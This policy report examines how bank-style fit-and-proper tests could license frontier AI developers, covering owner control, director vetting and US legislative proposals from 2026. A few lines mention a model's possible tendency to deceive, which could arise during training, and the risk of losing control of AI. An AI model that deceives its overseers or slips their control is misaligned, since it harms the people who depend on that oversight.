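# Fit-and-proper tests and corporate governance requirements for licensing frontier AI developers

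## What a fitness test for AI developers is and where the idea comes from

A fit-and-proper test is a regulator's check that the owners, directors and managers of a licensed company are honest, competent and free of disqualifying conflicts of interest. Banking regulators apply it before a bank opens and while it operates. Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. As of early December 2026, no US federal law requires them to hold a licence that depends on such a test, and they do not need any US regulator to approve their owners or executives before they train or release a model.

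Researchers and legislators have proposed licences for frontier AI since 2023. Most of the proposals concern what a model can do and whether it is safe to release. A smaller body of work, which includes the fitness test, concerns the company that develops the model.

### Licensing a company and approving a product

A licence is government permission that a company needs to carry on an activity. Regulators check different things in different industries before granting one, and the checks for banks and medicines differ about as much as those for any two industries.

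People who want to open a bank apply for a charter. The authority asks who is putting up the money, who will sit on the board and run the business, whether those people have relevant experience and a clean record, and what controls the bank will have. The charter covers a whole line of business for as long as the bank stays in good standing, so the authority does not approve each loan. It can attach conditions to the charter or revoke it.

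A drug maker needs permission to sell a drug, and even an honest, well-run company is refused if its drug fails the trials. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for AI rules modelled mainly on aircraft certification, calls this *approval regulation*, meaning that a firm may not sell a product, or in some cases develop it, until a regulator has accepted experiments demonstrating the product's safety. The American system for medicines took shape in 1938, after a liquid strep treatment killed over 100 people. The maker's laboratory had checked its taste, look and smell. In 1962 Congress added a requirement for clinical trials of effectiveness and extended the time the Food and Drug Administration had to refuse a drug from 60 days to 180.

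Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, trace the difference to what can go wrong after approval. A failure in a bank's procedures can suddenly make a safe financial product dangerous, whereas a medicine already on the shelf rarely becomes riskier because of something the manufacturer does later. AI developers look more like banks in this respect, since a company that runs its model on its own servers can change the model or its safeguards at any time. Regulators of products do look at companies too, as the 1938 law let officials inspect drug factories, but the permission they grant depends on the product.

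### Evaluation results and safety frameworks

Evaluation results are the findings of tests that measure an AI model's dangerous capabilities or its behaviour. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) described the usual method. Testers choose something the model should not do, such as helping to design a biochemical weapon, and try to get the model to do it, often through red-teaming, in which specialists attack the model as a hostile user would. Success shows that the model has the capability, but failure does not rule it out, because better testers might have succeeded. The paper called for tests that depend less on the tester's judgment and provide better evidence of whether a dangerous capability is present. *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith, 2024) pointed out that even leading developers were discovering new capabilities and safety problems after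 release.

A licence based on evaluation results can be no more reliable than the evaluations. A fitness test is appealing partly because much of its evidence, such as share registers, employment histories and board minutes, exists whether or not the evaluations work. The main open question is how much a regulator could determine from that kind of evidence.

A safety framework is a developer's document setting out which risks it tests for, what results trigger action and what that action is. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill from July, gives a fair picture of the usual contents. It would require a large developer's framework to cover the thresholds at which a capability counts as potentially catastrophic, the assessment of each model against them, and the decision whether to release the model or use it internally. The framework would also have to cover the security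 of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), the response to incidents, and the internal governance that makes sure staff follow the document. The thresholds are of no use without evaluation results, but a regulator can examine governance without testing a model, for example by checking whether anyone inside the company has the authority to enforce the thresholds. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the laws on safety frameworks that California, New York and Illinois have already passed.

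### The licensing proposals of 2023 and 2024

Anderljung and 23 colleagues proposed that governments consider requiring a licence to deploy a frontier model widely, and possibly another to develop one. The group came from universities, think tanks and AI companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. As with medicines, a developer would get the deployment licence by showing that it complied with a set of safety standards. The group saw a case for licensing development too, because thieves can steal a model before release, companies use models internally long before the public sees them, and some models may never go on general sale.

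The development licence slightly resembled a bank charter in that its holder would need adequate security and "risk-reducing organizational practices", such as a register of safety incidents and a risk assessment before each new training run. The paper cites as one precedent the federal programme for dangerous pathogens and toxins, which requires laboratories to register, submit to inspection and undergo security checks meant to keep unsuitable people away from the material. A footnote adds that at either stage a government could license "either the activity or the entity", but the paper does not develop the idea of licensing the entity. According to the paper, only the highest-risk activities would justify licensing of any kind, and a regulator without enough expertise would risk capture by the industry.

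Support for AI licensing in the Senate in 2023 was broad and focused mostly on models. *Certified Safe* lists statements supporting approval regulation from Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, the researcher Gary Marcus and Jason Matheny of the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Anderljung and colleagues quote Matheny, who asked for "guardrails around the models that are being built" and for security guarantees before deployment. In September 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a bipartisan framework that included licences for advanced models.

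Smith, an analyst at RAND, described what such licences might look like. A cloud provider such as Microsoft would hold one for its data centres, and OpenAI would need a second to train a model there and a third to release it. Smith's article opens with OpenAI's board dismissing Altman in November 2023 and his return within days, which it presents as proof that self-regulation has limits. But the licence conditions it recommends are information security, evaluations and monitoring after release, from which a regulator would have learned nothing about OpenAI's board.

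*Certified Safe* took the product approach furthest. A developer would need authorisation before a large training run, would agree a list of requirements with the regulator during training, and would then run experiments to show that the model met each one. *Certified Safe* acknowledges that nobody had a complete list of requirements that would guarantee a model's safety, or reliable experiments to demonstrate each one, and that a developer could avoid the process by using a model internally without permission.

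### The case for regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan sort AI rules by what triggers them. A model-based rule depends on a property of the model, usually the amount of computation used to train it. A use-based rule applies to a particular use of AI, such as screening job candidates. An entity-based rule applies to a company because of what the company is or does. Ball and Ramakrishnan favour entity-based rules for frontier AI.

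They give use-based rules a limited role because some of the worst dangers, such as a tendency to deceive, would arise during training, and the businesses that use a model have little chance of detecting them. Use-based rules can also apply very broadly. They argue that HB 1709, a 2025 Texas bill, might have required a firm to do an impact assessment to advertise a job on social media.

Their first complaint about model-based rules is that the thresholds become outdated. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024, covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. That same month OpenAI released o1, which improves its answers by computing for longer after the user asks a question. A count of training operations doesn't include that computation. o1-mini, a much smaller version, outperformed many frontier models in mathematics and coding and would almost certainly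 have fallen outside the bill. Training operations are also hard to count, because a legislator has to decide whether to include the computation spent on generating artificial training data, or on a run that crashed and had to start again. Regulators could keep updating the threshold, but developers would have a reason to stay just below it.

Some risks come from how a developer is managed rather than from its models. A foreign government might steal an algorithmic secret that the developer had guarded badly, an unvetted employee might sabotage safety systems, or the company might quietly abolish an internal body it had set up to prevent such things. This is the most useful part of the paper for a fitness test, because an inspector could look for these management failures without running any model evaluations.

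Ball and Ramakrishnan also worry that a law applying only to models with demonstrably dangerous properties would discourage developers from testing for those properties. The public depends heavily on developers for what it knows about these risks. The argument is sound but narrower than the other two. It does not apply to a threshold set in training computation, which a developer crosses whether or not it tests. A licensing authority could still discourage testing, however, by counting every alarming result against the company that reported it.

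Their sample trigger covers any person or company that spent more than $1 billion on research and development of general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They offer the figure as an illustration and say a legislature could count only spending on computing, or combine spending with a model threshold. They estimate that five to ten American firms are at the frontier.

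A developer might try to evade such a trigger by dividing its spending among several companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that courts and regulators have long experience with this kind of evasion, for example through the common-control tests of banking law, and that an attempt would be easy to spot with so few firms at the frontier. Another objection, under-coverage, is that dangerous capabilities may spread to developers well below the threshold. They reply that the leading firms would still pose distinctive risks and need rules of their own. They admit they have no very good answer for developers below the threshold, beyond investing heavily in making critical infrastructure harder to attack.

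They leave open what a covered company should have to do, partly because the two of them may disagree. The possibilities they mention range from disclosure, to a chief risk officer who reports to the board, to the constant inspection that nuclear plants receive. They do not propose a fit-and-proper test, which would go further by taking their comparison with banks literally and requiring of an AI developer what a bank regulator requires of a bank.

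### Federal proposals as of December 2026

In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order setting up federal reviews of new frontier models, according to a report carried by ArcaMax. The reviews are voluntary on paper, but the administration seems to have become stricter in practice since. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, write that a bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalise what the administration already does. They also report that a White House task force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

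In Congress, the FRONTIER Act comes closest to regulating companies. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026 with the Democrat Lori Trahan and four other members, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records its referral to two House committees. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out who would have to do what:

| Tier | Trigger | Main duties |
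|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model; report serious incidents |
| Large | Also has revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending over 36 months | Publish and follow a safety framework; commission a yearly audit of compliance |
| Very large | Also has revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of such spending over 36 months | Retain an independent verifier to assess its framework, governance and risk controls |

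This is the kind of hybrid Ball and Ramakrishnan thought possible, and it keeps a weakness they had identified. A company that spent $10 billion without training a model above 10²⁶ operations would have no obligations under the bill, and officials can raise the thresholds but not lower them. Spending by affiliates counts towards the total, which is meant to stop a developer from splitting itself up to stay under the threshold. But read literally, the definition of an affiliate in the text before the U.S. House of Representatives covers only control exercised through an intermediary, so it seems to leave out subsidiaries that the developer owns directly. This is probably a drafting error.

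The bill would license verifiers rather than developers. Verifiers would have to prove their independence from the AI industry, disclose their funding and show that their staff are technically qualified, and they could lose the licence if their independence lapsed. The July text therefore contains something close to a fitness test for verifiers, but a developer's owners, directors and executives would not need approval. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend work on a model, or its use, for limited periods after finding an imminent catastrophic risk.

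A separate Senate draft surfaced in September. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that negotiators wanted a legal duty of care for AI companies, a power to block unsafe models and an override of state laws. Under the version Reuters described in *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), the Secretary of Commerce could demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. That proof could concern a company's management as well as its models, depending on what the Secretary accepted. The draft is not among the three serious frontier bills that Hashim and colleagues counted on 4 December.

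The FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts are newer. Trahan has revised the FRONTIER Act, so far without Obernolte's formal support, and it no longer overrides stronger state laws. The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on 3 December according to a release carried by Targeted News Service, would require a licence for each advanced model before release. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican sponsor, would place government evaluators inside the companies and hold models to federal safety standards, though most of it would take effect only after 18 months. According to Hashim and colleagues, all three would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department to run evaluations, with the power to block dangerous models. Any bill that has not passed before the new Congress sits in January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

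Federal drafting has therefore moved towards licensing, but mostly of the kind that medicines undergo.

### What an authority would have to examine

An authority applying the banker's test to an AI developer would start with ownership, establishing who can direct the company through votes, appointment rights or contracts, regardless of how much equity they hold. It would then vet the directors and senior executives, and ask whether the board and the company's internal checks could stop a launch. Next, it would examine the company's safety management system, the habits of its staff, and its record of keeping or breaking its own commitments. Outside organisations already rate AI developers on some of these points, and the authority would have to decide how much weight to give those ratings. It would also need a way to grade management, and the obvious source is the long experience of bank examiners,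 including the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank in 2023. Finally, it would decide how much of its judgment still had to wait for evaluation results, and whether to grant, restrict or revoke the licence.

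## Checking who owns and controls the developer

A licensing authority would start with the owners, because owners choose the directors and can usually replace them. It would look for controlling owners, meaning the people or bodies able to direct the company, who may hold little of its equity. Bank regulators have checked for controlling owners in this way for decades.

### How bank regulators vet owners

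Anyone who wants to buy control of an insured American bank must give the federal regulator 60 days' written notice under the Change in Bank Control Act of 1978. The U.S. Code defines control as the power to direct the bank's management or policies, directly or indirectly, or to vote 25% or more of any class of its voting shares. The buyer must disclose their personal and business history, any criminal convictions, five years of financial statements, the source of the money and any plans to merge or reorganise the bank. The regulator must investigate the buyer's competence, experience, integrity and finances, and must check the buyer's information for itself. It can extend the notice period to 180 days. If it does not object in that time, the purchase can go ahead.

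The regulator may object on six grounds:

- The purchase would create or further a monopoly.
- It would substantially reduce competition, without a public benefit that clearly outweighs the harm.
- The buyer's finances, or the bank's prospects, might endanger the bank or its depositors.
- The competence, experience or integrity of the buyer or the proposed managers makes the purchase contrary to the interest of depositors or the public.
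- The buyer withholds information.
- The purchase would harm the federal deposit insurance fund.

The ground concerning competence and integrity would carry over to AI most easily, because it already mentions the public interest. In *Sletteland v. Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation* (1991), the D.C. Circuit read the Act as allowing regulators to refuse an acquisition that "shows the potential for future problems", so they do not have to wait for damage. A buyer who is refused can demand a hearing and then go to a court of appeals.

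The Federal Reserve, which applies the Act to bank holding companies and some state banks, adds a lower threshold. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Transactions requiring prior notice*, it presumes that a buyer with 10% or more of a class of voting shares has control if nobody else holds more of that class, or if the bank has registered its securities, as listed companies do. The buyer can try to rebut the presumption. The Federal Reserve also adds together the holdings of people acting in concert, and presumes that close relatives, companies under common control and parties to a voting agreement are acting in concert.

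When the buyer is a company, the Bank Holding Company Act usually applies instead. Under its test, set out in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Definitions* (2021), a company has control if it meets the 25% threshold or if it controls "in any manner" the election of a majority of directors. The second condition is important for OpenAI and Anthropic, where the body that chooses directors is not the largest investor.

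EU rules cover more shareholders. A qualifying holding is a stake of at least 10% of the capital or votes, or one of any size that gives significant influence over management. The European Union's *Directive 2013/36/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2013) requires a buyer to notify the regulator before acquiring such a holding, and again before reaching 20%, 30% or 50%. The regulator has up to 60 working days to decide, not counting pauses for further information, and the purchase is deemed approved if it doesn't object in that time.

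The European Union sets five criteria for judging a bank's prospective buyer: the buyer's reputation, the reputation and experience of the people who will run the bank, the buyer's financial soundness, the bank's ability to keep complying with the rules, and any reasonable suspicion of money laundering or terrorist financing. The compliance criterion includes whether the structure of the buyer's corporate group allows effective supervision. A regulator may refuse the purchase only on these criteria or because the buyer's information is incomplete, and it may not consider whether the market needs another bank.

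Both sets of rules apply when somebody buys a stake. The founders and main investors of AI developers already hold theirs, so a licensing authority would have to vet them when the developer first applied and use change-of-control rules after that.

### An invented applicant

Whether an owner gets vetted can depend on how the rules measure the owner's stake. Suppose an AI developer has 100 shares. The founder owns 12 with ten votes each, and other people own 88 with one vote each. The founder then has 120 of the 208 votes, or 57.7%. An outside investor with 20 of the one-vote shares has 20% of the equity, 9.6% of all votes and 22.7% of the one-vote shares.

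| What the authority counts | Founder | Investor | Who gets vetted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equity only, 25% threshold | 12% | 20% | Neither |
| All votes, 25% threshold | 57.7% | 9.6% | Founder |
| US rules, two separate classes | 100% of class | 22.7% of class | Founder; investor if the company is listed or nobody holds more one-vote shares |
| US rules, one combined class | 57.7% | 20% | Founder; investor only if the company is listed |
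| EU rules, capital or votes | 57.7% of votes | 20% of capital | Both |

A regulator that looked only at equity would miss the person who can win every vote. The two US rows differ because of how the Federal Reserve defines a class of shares. It treats shares as one class if they vote together on everything except matters that affect only one kind of share. It then takes the higher of a holder's percentage of the shares and percentage of the votes, so the investor's figure is 20%, not 9.6%. The founder holds more of the combined class than the investor does, so the 10% presumption applies to the investor only if the company is listed. Most of the independent AI developers have been private for most of their existence, so this gap in the presumption would have mattered.

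*Control over securities*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, treats a person who holds warrants (rights to buy new shares) as already holding the shares. If the investor also had warrants for seven one-vote shares, they would hold 27 of 107 votes, or 25.2%, and would need vetting under either US row. An AI authority would want a similar rule, because investors in young technology companies often hold instruments that convert into shares later.

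### Foreign owners and the nuclear rule

Under the Atomic Energy Act, as quoted in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Foreign Ownership, Control, or Domination (FOCD) of Commercial Nuclear Power Plants*, no company may receive a reactor licence if the Commission has grounds to think that a foreign person, company or government owns, controls or dominates it. Congress set no percentage, and a staff paper from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2016) explains that no level of foreign ownership is automatically safe or disqualifying. The staff had approved more than 50% only once, when US citizens owned most of the foreign parent's stock.

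According to the law firm K&L Gates (2026), the bar on foreign ownership ended a plan for more reactors at Calvert Cliffs in Maryland after the American partner withdrew and left the French company EDF as the only applicant. Congress relaxed the bar in 2024. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Exceptions From Foreign Ownership, Control, or Domination* (2026), a rule effective 7 July 2026, exempts owners from 37 countries, provided the Commission finds that the licence would not harm national security or public health and safety. The countries are India and, except for Turkey, the members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies.

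If Congress copied this list for AI, a Japanese investor such as SoftBank would be exempt, but Gulf sovereign funds would not. Gulf investors hold minority stakes in several American developers. The bar would apply to those developers only if the authority found that the stakes amounted to control or domination, and it would have no numerical threshold for deciding this.

### OpenAI's foundation and the attorneys general

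In October 2025 OpenAI reorganised its for-profit arm as a public benefit corporation, a company that has a stated public purpose alongside its duty to shareholders. The American Bazaar reported that the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation initially held 26%, Microsoft about 27%, and employees and other investors 47%. According to the Daiwa Institute of Research (2026), OpenAI then raised $122 billion in March 2026, mainly from Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank, at a valuation of about $852 billion. OpenAI put the foundation's stake after that round at over $180 billion, which is a little over a fifth of that valuation.

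The foundation controls the company through a special class of stock, Class N, regardless of that fraction. Class N gives the foundation's board the sole power to appoint the company's directors. The company needs the foundation's written approval to sell material assets, change its mission or, with an exception for acquisitions, create other shares that vote on directors. These terms come from a memorandum that OpenAI signed with the California Attorney General (2025). The memorandum uses "sole" for the power to appoint directors but not for the power to remove them, so a licensing authority would need to read the company's charter to find out whether other shareholders can also remove them.

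Under the banking tests, the foundation is clearly a controlling owner. It has no owners of its own, so the authority would vet its directors. Microsoft's 27% stake in October 2025 would have been a qualifying holding in Europe, where the test counts shares of capital. In the United States, the result would depend on what Microsoft's shares can vote on and how much later funding rounds diluted them.

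The attorneys general of Delaware and California reviewed OpenAI's reorganisation because they supervise charities, and both set conditions for not objecting. Most of the safety conditions concern the foundation's Safety and Security Committee. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) records that the committee stays with the foundation and can require safeguards, up to halting a release, even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, may not sit on the company's board but can attend all its meetings. The company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns, when they decide safety and security questions. California's memorandum adds a contract giving the committee an effective right of approval over the company's actions on safety and security.

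California also obtained something like a change-of-control rule. The foundation must give the state 21 days' notice before it consents to a change in control of the company, a change of mission or a weakening of its Class N rights. The attorney general can hire experts to review the proposal at the foundation's expense, and a San Francisco court would settle disputes. This is the closest thing to owner supervision that any American AI developer has. It is weaker than the banking version because the state has no explicit power to refuse and would have to go to court. It also includes no assessment of whether the foundation's directors are competent. Because it rests on charity law, it could not be used to supervise a developer that never belonged to a charity.

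### Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Google DeepMind

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, but its safeguard is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which holds a class of shares that carry no claim on profits but can elect some of the directors, rising over time to a majority. Anthropic said in 2023 that the trustees have no financial stake in the company and choose their successors, and that a large enough supermajority of shareholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Under the holding-company test, the trust would control Anthropic once it could elect a majority of the directors. The Federal Reserve also presumes that trustees act in concert with their trust, so the authority would have good reason to vet each trustee, even though the trustees have no financial stake. It would also need to know how large the supermajority must be and whether a few big investors could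 form one.

Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta. He had about 61% of the votes in 2025 with roughly 13% of the stock, through shares that carry ten votes each, much like those of the invented founder. xAI has belonged to SpaceX since February 2026, and Elon Musk controls SpaceX. Google DeepMind is part of Alphabet, where Larry Page and Sergey Brin together have just over half the votes and each has roughly a quarter. Alphabet is a listed company, so the 10% presumption would cover both even if one fell below 25%.

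The authority could identify these people from public documents in an afternoon, but deciding what to do about them is much harder. A bank regulator can stop an unsuitable buyer, whereas this authority would be judging founders who already have control, and refusing them would mean forcing them to sell or give up votes. It might prefer to impose a condition, such as moving the AI business into a subsidiary with its own board and a written limit on the parent's instructions. The European criterion about group structure would support such a condition at Alphabet and SpaceX, where the parent's directors must divide their attention between the AI developer and several other businesses.

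### Do the special structures bind anyone?

A foundation or trust can give the final decision on a launch to people who don't gain from it, whereas an ordinary board answers to shareholders who do. Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era* reports that even Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee who had campaigned against the reorganisation, saw "silver linings" in the mission-only rule for safety decisions and the committee's power to halt releases. Founder control can also be defended, because a founder with a majority can accept a costly delay that other shareholders would punish, but nobody can overrule a founder who prefers not to delay.

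Critics doubt that OpenAI's foundation is independent enough to use its powers. According to OpenAI Report Card, a website hostile to the company, nine of the foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board. The exceptions are Kolter and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who joined in September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline for adding a second director who is not on the company's board. The other nine must consider only the mission on safety questions but must also consider shareholders on other matters, and an outsider could rarely prove which they had in mind. The foundation also has a financial conflict of interest, because halting an important release could reduce the value of its stake in the company by billions.

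The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) quotes a critic, Weissman, who called the nonprofit's control of OpenAI "illusory" and saw no sign that the nonprofit had ever made the company follow its values. That is a slight overstatement, since the nonprofit's board did use its legal power to dismiss Sam Altman in 2023. But the board reinstated him after most of the staff threatened to follow him to Microsoft, which had offered them jobs.

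Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level, and that outsiders should judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". An authority could apply that advice to a developer's owners by asking for a list of every occasion on which the foundation or trust had delayed a release, changed a decision or replaced a director against management's wishes. An empty list would give the authority little reason to give the structure much credit, though it would not prove the structure useless, since management may have avoided proposals it expected to lose.

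### Suppliers, lenders and customers

Microsoft influenced the 2023 events at OpenAI through its money, computers and job offers, without a seat on the board. A test that starts from shareholdings would miss most of this influence. The Change in Bank Control Act applies only when voting stock changes hands, so under a similar rule, a cloud company that supplied all of a developer's computing but owned no shares would never have to file a notice.

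A developer's share register can leave out important ties to other companies, such as OpenAI's contracts with Microsoft. Fortune (2025) reported that the companies' October 2025 deal ended Microsoft's exclusive cloud rights but kept its access to OpenAI's technology through 2032. A further change in April 2026 left OpenAI freer to make large deals with other companies, according to the Daiwa Institute of Research. Amazon is now both an investor in OpenAI and a business partner. Amazon and Google each own part of Anthropic and supply it with computing.

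Banking law offers a partial model for checking who controls a company. A Federal Reserve rule for the parent companies of savings banks, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2021), covers agreements under which one company directs or significantly influences another's general management or core business decisions. The Federal Reserve also treats buying a defaulted loan secured by a bank's voting shares as buying the shares. A foreign bank must report loans secured by 25% or more of a class of an American bank's shares. Similar rules on lending would suit AI developers that borrow heavily to build data centres.

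An ordinary cloud contract would probably fall outside all of these, because it gives the supplier no formal say in management. The authority could ask a developer to file any contract whose loss would stop its training runs or remove a large part of its revenue. It could then check those contracts for exclusivity, termination rights, access to model weights and promised release dates. A customer with a contractual delivery date for the next model has some influence over when the safety work ends, and the authority could require the developer to renegotiate the delivery clause. It could do much less about the unstated influence of a supplier that is free to fill a rival's chip order first.

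## Vetting directors and senior executives

After identifying the owners, the authority would assess the people who run the company. The European Central Bank (ECB), which directly supervises the 112 most significant banks in the euro area, assesses every director those banks appoint. The ECB's *Guide to fit and proper assessments* (2021) explains how its staff apply the five criteria in EU law: experience, reputation, conflicts of interest and independence of mind, time commitment, and the collective suitability of the board.

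### A European assessment, step by step

Suppose a large bank nominates someone from a payments company as chief executive. The candidate has eight years' experience in finance. Three years ago a regulator fined the payments company over failures in a division the candidate ran. The candidate also owns 2% of a firm that sells software to the bank, and is a non-executive director of three other companies.

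The ECB presumes that a chief executive has enough experience after ten years in banking or finance, if a significant part of that time was in senior management and it ended no more than two years ago. It expects ten years from a non-executive chair, five from other executive directors and three from other non-executives. Our candidate does not meet the threshold, but the ECB would not automatically refuse them. The bank could argue that a training plan, or the other directors' knowledge, compensates for the missing experience.

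The fine bears on the candidate's reputation and would count against them if it resulted from something they did or failed to do as head of the division. ECB staff would look at the size of the penalty, the candidate's conduct since, and how open they had been about it. They would also ask what the candidate did to prevent the wrongdoing and whether they could have done more. The ECB rarely refuses a candidate over one minor penalty alone, and it normally disregards findings more than five years old. But a candidate fails if their conduct leaves "any material doubt" about their ability to ensure sound and prudent management. A pending prosecution is relevant even though the candidate is presumed innocent.

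The ECB treats a stake above 1% in a supplier as a material conflict of interest, so it could tell the candidate to sell the shares or to stay out of decisions about that supplier. Independence of mind is the willingness to challenge colleagues, question executives and resist groupthink. It is harder to check because, as the ECB acknowledges, it shows mainly once a person has started the job.

A director of a large bank may hold one executive and two non-executive directorships, or four non-executive ones. Seats within one corporate group count as one, and seats at charities don't count. A candidate over the limit would have to give up a seat or ask for permission to keep an extra one. The bank also has to show that its board as a whole understands the business and its risks. If the bank's review had found the board weak on technology, a candidate's technology background would help.

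New chief executives and chairs of the main bank in a group must normally attend an interview. The ECB may hold a second interview about a specific concern, such as a past dismissal. It can then approve the candidate, refuse them, or approve them with conditions, but only uses conditions for defects that are easy to fix. The European Association of Co-operative Banks (EACB) complained that the draft guide was too prescriptive on experience, time and reputation, and that parts of it raised concerns about fundamental rights.

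### Named responsibilities in Britain

Britain's Senior Managers and Certification Regime, in force since 2016, adds a record of who is responsible for what, which would be valuable in an AI company. Each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities, and regulators can penalise managers who fail to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach in their area. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 over a computer migration that locked customers out of their accounts in 2018. Below the senior managers, firms themselves must certify every year that staff who could do significant harm are fit for their jobs.

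The government is now loosening the regime. HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) sets out plans to remove certification from statute and to let firms fill some senior posts by vetting candidates and notifying the regulator. Firms could also apply for time-limited or conditional approvals. Regulators can already impose such limits and conditions but rarely do, because the formal notice carries a stigma. The government and the regulators want to halve the regime's burden. EconoTimes' *UK Regulators Propose Ending Certification for About 139,000 People* (2026) reported that the October proposals on certification would save an estimated £229.9 million a year. According to the UK Parliament's *Financial Services and Markets Bill [HL]* (2026), the bill containing the legal changes was still in the Commons in late November.

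Most of the 58 respondents to the Treasury's consultation supported the changes, and several called the certificate a formality. A minority worried that a firm might approve an unsuitable person under pressure from its group's headquarters. Law360's *FCA Senior Manager Reforms Could Open Door To Bad Apples* reported a similar warning from lawyers. By contrast, EU regulators' draft guidelines would make assessments mandatory for chief financial officers and heads of control functions at large banks, according to the *Consultation paper on the review of the Joint ESMA and EBA Guidelines* from CNMV, the Spanish securities regulator.

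### Objecting to and removing bankers in the United States

A healthy, established American bank can appoint a chief executive without asking its regulator. The regulator vets the proposed management when a bank applies for its charter. After that, a bank must generally give advance notice of new directors and senior executives only if it is in trouble or short of capital. The regulator can then object to an appointee on grounds of competence, experience, character or integrity. People with convictions for crimes of dishonesty generally need official consent to take any job at a bank.

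Removing somebody who already has the job is much harder. The regulator has to prove misconduct, such as an unsafe practice or a breach of duty. It must also show that the misconduct harmed the bank or its depositors or benefited the banker, and involved personal dishonesty or a wilful or continuing disregard for the bank's safety. Evidence that gave a European regulator a material doubt about an executive could fall far short of this test. An AI authority that could only remove people would therefore have much less influence over appointments than one that approved appointments in advance.

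### Does vetting keep out bad bankers?

Banks notified the ECB of 1,672 fit-and-proper procedures in 2025. The ECB had concerns in 40.85% of its assessments, but attached conditions, obligations or recommendations to only 9.15% of its decisions, including 27 conditions and 122 obligations. Banks withdrew 30 applications, about 1.8% of the procedures notified, after the ECB raised serious doubts. The ECB's figures don't include a count of formal refusals. The most common concerns were time commitment, experience and conflicts of interest; reputation was not among them.

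A low rate of withdrawals may mean that the check works, because banks expect it and avoid nominating doubtful people. It may also mean that the ECB is lenient. To tell the two apart, a researcher would need to know whom the banks would have appointed without the check.

The British evidence has a similar problem. In a 2020 evaluation, the PRA found that about 95% of the firms it surveyed thought the regime had a positive effect on individuals' behaviour. But the firms were answering their own regulator, and the survey had no comparison group. The PRA's *Review of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SM&CR)* (2026) repeats that the regime is widely thought to have made firms safer, but gives no measurement.

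Academic studies mostly test whether directors' backgrounds predict results, not whether vetting works. Harald Hau and Marcel Thum (2009) examined the biographies of 593 supervisory board members at Germany's 29 largest banks and found that banks whose boards had less financial competence lost more in the financial crisis. Vicente Cuñat and Luis Garicano (2010) found that Spanish savings banks had worse loans when their chairmen lacked banking experience or postgraduate education. However, Bernadette Minton, Jérôme Taillard and Rohan Williamson (2014) found that American banks with more financial experts among their independent directors took more risk before the crisis and performed worse during it. All three studies are observational, so other differences between the banks may explain the results. We think experience helps directors understand risks but doesn't reliably make them more cautious.

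The best-known British vetting failure is the approval of Paul Flowers, a Methodist minister whose only banking job had been in his youth. He became chairman of the Co-operative Bank in 2010. The Financial Services Authority, then the regulator, interviewed and approved him, relying on two deputy chairmen to provide the financial experience he lacked. In 2013 the bank disclosed a £1.5 billion capital shortfall and Flowers left. Later that year he told a parliamentary committee that the bank had about £3 billion of assets, when it had about £47 billion. In 2018 the Financial Conduct Authority banned him from the industry over his personal conduct, including his misuse of a work phone and email account.

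Sir Christopher Kelly's independent review traced much of the bank's shortfall to its 2009 merger with the Britannia Building Society, before Flowers became chairman, so his approval alone does not explain the losses. In 2016 the PRA also banned the bank's former chief executive, Barry Tootell, and another senior executive, Keith Alderson, both of whom had much more relevant experience than Flowers. A stricter experience test would have stopped Flowers but probably not them. The case is most useful as a warning about compensating factors. The deputy chairmen seemed a reasonable way to make up for the chairman's weaknesses, but the regulator needed to check afterwards whether they were doing so.

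### Which AI posts would need approval

A bank's list of posts wouldn't transfer directly, because some of the most consequential people in an AI company have no seat on the board. An authority could start with this list:

| Post | What the holder would answer for |
|---|---|
| Chief executive | The company as a whole, including the accuracy of what the board is told |
| Chair of the board, chair of any safety committee | Independent challenge to the executives |
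| Head of research or training | Starting, pausing and stopping training runs |
| Head of safety testing | Evaluations, and reporting bad results to the board |
| Head of security | Protecting model weights from thieves and insiders |
| Head of deployment | Public releases and the company's internal use of its models |

Google DeepMind and xAI belong to larger groups, so the list of people to vet would have to include some at the parent company. British financial regulation already has a category for employees and officers of other group companies who have significant influence over the regulated firm. The Prudential Regulation Authority can identify such a person itself and expect the firm to apply for approval.

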